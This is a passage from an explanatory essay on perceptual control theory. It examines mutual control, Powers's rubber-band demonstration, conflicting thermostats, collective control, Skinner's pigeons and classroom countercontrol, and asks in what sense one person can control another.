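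An observer has to decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret it as pursuing that goal. Virgo and colleagues do not think these choices are arbitrary, since the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. They also suggest ways to do without the observer, such as studying every possible choice at once or scoring the choices numerically. Another is to use a biological criterion and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. This would give a bacterium a goal that no observer had chosen, but it would give a thermostat the wrong goal, because a thermostat can survive in a room at 5 °C.

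## Two controllers that act on each other

A room has no goals, so it never deliberately helps or resists its thermostat. When two people deal with each other, both have goals, and each may be able to use the other. Principia Cybernetica Web describes mutual control as a more complex relation that combines two asymmetric control relations.

### The logic of mutual control

If control is asymmetric in the logician's sense and holds between whole systems, this description contradicts itself, because Ann's control of Ben would rule out Ben's control of Ann.

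The contradiction disappears if each relation concerns a particular variable. Ann may control one variable in Ben while Ben controls a different variable in Ann. Similarly, two friends can owe each other money, one for a meal and the other for a train ticket, and each debt still has a debtor and a creditor.

But the logician's asymmetry is then trivial if the first quantity belongs only to Ben, because Ben cannot control in Ann a quantity she does not have. It can fail if the quantity belongs to both parties. Two drivers on a motorway may both keep the gap between their cars at 30 metres, one by looking ahead and the other by looking in the mirror. Each controls the gap against changes in the other's speed, so the relation can run both ways even for a single variable. Only the looser asymmetry still holds, in which a controller perceives a variable and acts on it, and the variable does neither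 to the controller.

### The rubber-band demonstration

Powers devised a demonstration in which two people control different things through the same physical connection. The psychologist Philip Runkel (2003) gives instructions for it in *Do it yourself*. Two people, Ann and Ben, knot together two identical rubber bands, each three or four inches long. Each person hooks a finger through one end, and they stretch the bands just above a table with a mark on it. Ben has to keep the knot over the mark. Ann moves her end slowly and smoothly, because nobody can correct for a movement faster than their reaction time allows.

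Ben's finger soon mirrors every movement of Ann's, pulling back when hers pulls back and circling when hers circles. A newcomer might think he is copying her and not notice that the knot is staying still.

Runkel applies Powers's test for a controlled variable. When Ann pulls her finger back six inches, the knot moves three inches if Ben holds his finger still, but it hardly moves if he is controlling the knot. He should still be able to control the knot when Ann's hand is hidden from him, but not when the knot is hidden.

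Along a line through the mark, let a be the position of Ann's hand, b that of Ben's hand and k that of the knot, all in inches from the mark. Then

k = (a + b)/2.

If Ben wants the knot at r, he has to put his hand at b = 2r − a. Ann can therefore bring his hand to a point g of her choice by putting her own hand at a = 2r − g.

Suppose Ann wants Ben's hand 6 inches to the right of the mark, and Ben wants the knot on the mark. She holds her hand 6 inches to the left, and he moves his 6 inches to the right to keep the knot on the mark. If he then decides to keep the knot an inch to the left of the mark, he moves his hand in to 4 inches. She notices and pulls 2 inches further left, and he moves his hand back out to 6. The knot is now where Ben wants it and his hand is where Ann wants it, so each controls something through the other and neither has to give way.

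Ann's last correction distinguishes her from the weather. In the heated room, the outdoor temperature determined the heating almost as exactly as Ann determines the position of Ben's hand, but when someone turned the dial, the weather did not correct the change in heating.

Powers's 1988 note on asymmetry covers this situation in the case where both sides respond strongly to their inputs. Its equations, in which r and d are the inputs from elsewhere, are

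a = K(r + p)

p = E(a + d).

With K = 100 and E = −100, for example, p = −0.9999r − 0.01d and a = 0.01r − 0.9999d. Each side's input sets the other side's output and barely affects its own. This is mutual control if r and d are both goals, but the equations are the same if d is only the weather.

### What viewers see

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) studied a filmed version of the demonstration. The two people held pens through the ends of the bands, so their movements left lines on a whiteboard. In the 32-second video, the person on the left kept the knot over a dot. Viewers said what instruction they thought that person was following.

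None of the 102 people in the first study gave the right answer. In an online study, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before got it right. Many viewers thought the person was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite or drawing a picture. In a third study, the researchers told some viewers to watch the knot closely and others to watch the pen. Five of the 40 watching the knot were right, and so were four of the 39 watching the pen.

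The researchers also built a computer model with two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal distance from the dot and one for its vertical distance. They gave it the demonstrator's movements, taken from the video, and compared its output with the movements of the other person's pen. The correlation was 0.98, and the typical error was about 3% of the range of movement. The model fit best when its goal was slightly to one side of the dot, which the researchers attributed to the angle from which the person saw the board. With the goal exactly on the dot, the error was 7%.

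This shows that a system that perceives only the knot can produce the mirrored drawing as a side effect. It does not show that the person was such a system, since a model that mirrored the demonstrator's pen would draw nearly the same line. Runkel's piece of cardboard is a better test of that. The researchers also did not ask the demonstrator to steer the other person's pen to chosen places, so they did not measure control in that direction. But the kangaroos mirrored the demonstrator's drawing, so a demonstrator who wanted a particular picture could probably have got one.

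### Two thermostats with different settings

Ann and Ben can both succeed because they control different variables. Now suppose that two climate-control units, each able to heat and cool, share a room when it is 0 °C outside. One has a setting of 20 °C and the other of 22 °C, and each responds with 100 degrees of heating or cooling per degree of error. If p is the room's temperature,

a₁ = 100(20 − p)

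a₂ = 100(22 − p)

p = a₁ + a₂.

Putting the first two equations into the third gives p = 4,200 − 200p, so p = 4,200/201, or about 20.9 °C. The first unit removes 89.55 degrees and the second adds 110.45.

The temperature is stable, but neither unit has reached its goal. If both dials were set to 21 °C, the room would settle at exactly the same 20.9 °C, with each unit adding only 10.45 degrees. With different settings, the units work almost ten times as hard for the same result, and nobody could tell from the temperature alone that the settings differ.

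The pair also resists disturbances better than either unit alone. If the outdoor temperature drops by ten degrees, the room cools by about 0.05 degrees, compared with about 0.1 degrees with one unit.

The conflict becomes worse if each unit keeps changing its output for as long as it has an error, as in Kennaway's model. The equations are then

da₁/dt = k(20 − p)

da₂/dt = k(22 − p).

Adding the two equations gives dp/dt = 2k(21 − p), so the room settles at 21 °C. Subtracting the first from the second gives d(a₂ − a₁)/dt = 2k, so the gap between heating and cooling widens at a steady rate forever. At 21 °C, each unit still has an error of one degree, so it keeps increasing its output.

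In practice, one controller reaches its limit. If the first unit can remove at most 50 degrees, the second raises its output to 72 and brings the room to 22 °C. Runkel sets up the same conflict by adding a second mark a quarter of an inch from the first. Two people each try to keep the knot over their own mark, and if both persist, a band breaks.

In these equations, the effort grows without positive feedback, since each unit acts only to reduce its own error. The sociologist Randall Collins, by contrast, relies heavily on positive feedback to explain how human conflicts escalate, but does not specify it mathematically. *Cycles of Conflict*, by the sociologist Kent McClelland, offers a computational alternative that simulates people as control systems of the kind Powers described.

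### Who controls a contested variable

McClelland had introduced the idea of *collective control* in 1993, at a meeting of researchers who followed Powers. Martin Taylor explains in *Powers of Perceptual Control* that when several controllers act on one variable, the variable resists an outsider's push as if a single controller were holding it. The gain of this virtual controller is the sum of the individual gains, and its goal lies between the individual goals, closer to those of the controllers with higher gains. For the two units, the gain is 200 and the goal is 21 °C. If the second unit had a gain of 300 instead of 100, the goal would be 21.5 °C.

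Taylor distinguishes collective control from side effects that add up. Many people's use of energy warms the climate, but he does not count the warming as collective control because presumably none of them is trying to make it warmer.

It is hard to say which unit controls the temperature in the shared room. In *Social Control* (Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, 1992), an edited email discussion, Powers gives a criterion for control. If A controls B, A prevents disturbances from changing B significantly and also determines the state in which B stays. Neither unit alone meets the second condition. Turning the first dial down from 20 to 18 °C lowers the room's temperature by only one degree, because the other unit resists the change.

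A person who understood this could still get 20 °C by setting the first dial to 18.2. On Dennett's definition, that person would control the temperature, at least within the unit's limits. But this works only while nobody changes the other dial. If the person who wants 22 °C does the same, both dials will move further and further from the temperature either person wants.

Alternatively, the pair may control the temperature even though neither unit does. The goal of 21 °C is not stored anywhere, but Watt's governor had no stored target speed either. The difficulty is that the pair may hold steady something that nobody perceives. In Taylor's example, one person controls x + y and another, who sees things from a slightly different angle, controls 1.2x + 0.8y. An outsider might conclude that someone was controlling 1.1x + 0.9y, though neither person is.

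Marken's book chapter *Social Control* (2021) takes the stricter view that a variable in such a conflict only appears to be under control. Powers's test supports this view. An outsider who only disturbs the room's temperature will find an apparent controller with a goal of 21 °C. But the last step of the test is to block the controller's perception, and this virtual controller has no sensor of its own. If the first unit is disconnected, the room goes to about 21.8 °C, near the second unit's goal, and if the second is disconnected, it goes to about 19.8 °C. The test therefore finds two controllers, neither of which reaches its goal. It would be reasonable to say that the pair stabilises the temperature but nothing controls it.

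### Skinner's pigeon

B. F. Skinner trained pigeons with apparatus that delivered food when they pecked. He wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that the apparatus conspicuously controls the pigeon, "but we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon" (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

Marken argued against this idea of reciprocal control in the 1992 discussion. When he lifts a glass, he said, the glass has no control over where it goes, and if it did, he would be in conflict with it. He allowed two exceptions, when the two systems are cooperating and when they control variables that do not conflict. His example of the second was an experimenter who controls a pigeon's pecking rate while the pigeon controls how much food it gets. This is Skinner's own case, so by allowing it Marken conceded most of what Skinner claimed.

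Powers's simple model of the lever-pressing rat shows how this could work. Suppose a pigeon keeps its food at three pellets a minute. An experimenter who wants 60 pecks a minute can require 20 pecks per pellet. If the pigeon's goal falls to two pellets a minute, its pecking drops to 40, and the experimenter can bring it back to 60 by requiring 30 pecks per pellet. The food corresponds to the knot in the rubber bands, and the pecking to Ben's hand. As Marken noted, the arrangement may fail if the experimenter demands more pecks than the pigeon can produce.

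Skinner and Marken disagreed partly about what "control" means. Marken summarised Skinner as holding that the pigeon's behaviour controls the experimenter's controlling. In that loose sense, anything that influences an experimenter controls the experimenter. The pigeon controls its food in a stricter sense, because it changes its pecking to get the amount it wants.

Powers made a similar point about rewarding a child with chocolate syrup. The reward works only because the child likes syrup, and vinegar would not work. Powers concluded that the child uses the adult's rule to control the supply of syrup, and that the adult's rewards do not cause the child's behaviour. He was right about the child, but he dismissed the adult's part too quickly. If the adult stops rewarding quiet and starts rewarding a tidy room, the child may well tidy the room, so the adult can control what the child does for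 syrup while the child controls how much syrup arrives.

The adult also takes on work. Powers said in the 1992 discussion that anyone who controls people through rewards must be the only source of those rewards, or at least the easiest one, and must be ready at any hour to hand them out whenever somebody does the right thing.

### Countercontrol

People who notice that somebody is controlling them often resist or try to escape, which Skinner called *countercontrol*. In a passage reproduced in a blog post, *question of control* (2012), he lists ways of escaping a controller, such as moving out of range, resigning, leaving a religion or playing truant. Countercontrol can also be as mild as not complying or as serious as physical aggression.

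A person can end the relation by escaping, but the rubber bands suggest that they can also reverse it, more subtly. A teacher who wants a quiet classroom may stop the lesson whenever somebody talks. A pupil who has noticed this can stop the lesson by talking. The teacher is now in Ben's position, restoring the quiet each time, and the pupil is in Ann's, choosing when the teacher will do it. In the 1992 discussion, Powers said that the manipulator sees the disturbance as a result to control, while the other person sees it as an outside event that upsets something they are trying to control.

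*Countercontrol* (Carey and Bourbon, 2005) reports two studies in which 1,046 primary school pupils in Australia and New Zealand filled in a questionnaire about countercontrol, and their 70 teachers filled in separate questionnaires. About 10% of the pupils reported engaging in countercontrol frequently. The pupils' answers varied with their gender and satisfaction with school, among other things, but not with anything the researchers measured about the teachers.

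The last result counts somewhat against the idea that a certain type of teacher provokes countercontrol, though the questionnaires may not have measured the characteristics of teachers that matter. The studies also rely on children's reports about themselves, so they show that a substantial minority of pupils think they use countercontrol, but not how often they succeed. Finding that out would require something like Powers's test, in which an observer changes the teacher's behaviour and sees whether the pupil acts to change it back.

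### Conflict, cooperation and communication

Principia Cybernetica classifies interactions between control systems by the systems' goals. Turchin and Heylighen call the interaction communication if there are no fixed goals, conflict if the systems have distinct goals, and cooperation if they have the same goals. They treat all three as symmetric, meaning that each system's action on the other is of fundamentally the same kind.

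Mutual control can be symmetric as a whole even though it consists of two asymmetric relations, just as two friends who owe each other ten pounds are in the same position. The harmonic oscillator, which Turchin and Heylighen put in the same class, lacks the separate goals and representations needed to form two control relations.

Distinct goals aren't enough for two controllers to conflict. Ann's goal concerns Ben's hand and Ben's concerns the knot, and both can get what they want. Marken defines conflict as two or more systems having goals that set different values for the same variable, as the two climate-control units do.

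Even this is slightly too narrow, since goals for different variables can also be incompatible. Suppose Ben also decides to keep his hand away from a hot lamp that stands exactly where Ann wants his hand. Their goals now conflict over the hand, but Ben's own two goals also conflict, because as long as Ann holds still, he can keep the knot on the mark only by putting his hand by the lamp.

Cooperation does not require a leader. In another of Runkel's games, four people join four rubber bands in a loop and attach another band to each knot. Each person holds one outer band. When somebody tells them to make a square, they quickly do so without discussing it, although every movement by one person disturbs the other three corners. They share a goal for the shape, and each acts on one corner. This fits Marken's definition of cooperation as producing a result that two or more systems can only bring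 about together.

Two controllers can have the same goal without cooperating in this sense. Two heating units with the same setting share the work, but either could do it alone. Controllers can also conflict when they have the same kind of goal. Two children who want to hold the same toy could each describe their goal as "I have the toy", but they conflict because "I" refers to a different child each time.

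Communication is the hardest of the three to fit into the scheme. Friends who are chatting may change each other's opinions without trying to. But someone asking for directions has a clear goal, and so does a salesperson. Communication is better understood as a way for people to influence each other, whether in conflict, in cooperation or for no fixed purpose.

Marken adds manipulation, in which one system tries to control another's behaviour, to Turchin and Heylighen's list of types. The rubber bands are a harmless example. If Ann controls Ben's hand while he cares only about the knot, their goals differ without conflicting, and the interaction is asymmetric. She perceives and steers something he does, whereas he need not know that she has a goal.

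### Controlling another person

Ann controls Ben's hand only by making use of his goal for the knot. She does not choose that goal, and her control ends if he stops caring about the knot or lets go of the band. Marken wrote in his foreword to Powers's papers that living control systems "control and cannot be controlled". The rubber-band example refutes this if it means that nobody can control anything another person does. The claim is more defensible if it means that one person can control another's actions only by making use of goals the other already has.

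The claim that one person controls another is therefore incomplete. We need to know which variable the first person controls, over what range, and which of the other person's goals that control depends on. We also need to know what the other person would lose by giving up those goals. Ben would lose nothing by abandoning the knot, but a hungry pigeon cannot easily stop wanting food.

Marken's account of his own job shows why it matters whether each side has alternatives. His employer controlled some of what he did, he controlled how much money he received, and both accepted a little less than they wanted. He expected conflict if the company were the only one in town and insisted on work he did not want to do. The exchange of work for money could look the same in both cases, but in the second he could escape the company's control only by giving up his income, while the company could presumably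 do without him.

This may be why people readily say that a sole employer controls its workers, or that a guard controls a prisoner, even though each side influences the other. The weaker party often controls something, such as what time the guard brings water, but it cannot easily give up the goals that the stronger party relies on.

Controlling the goals themselves would be a deeper kind of control. Gary Cziko, another participant in the 1992 discussion, argued that nobody else could directly change his goals, but that growing up in a society presents problems that may lead a person to reorganise their goals, usually in ways that suit the culture. This leaves room for indirect control. A parent who wants a child to value honesty can watch how the child's attitudes develop and adjust the lessons and examples accordingly. The parent acts on the child's goals and perceives the results, but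 both processes are slow and very uncertain.

Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community whose planners shape its members' behaviour through rewards. In 1967 a group founded Twin Oaks, in Virginia, on the book's principles. Tom Bourbon, who corresponded with a resident in the 1980s, reported that within two or three years the members had abandoned many of the principles meant to shape their behaviour, because those principles stood in the way of the free community they wanted.
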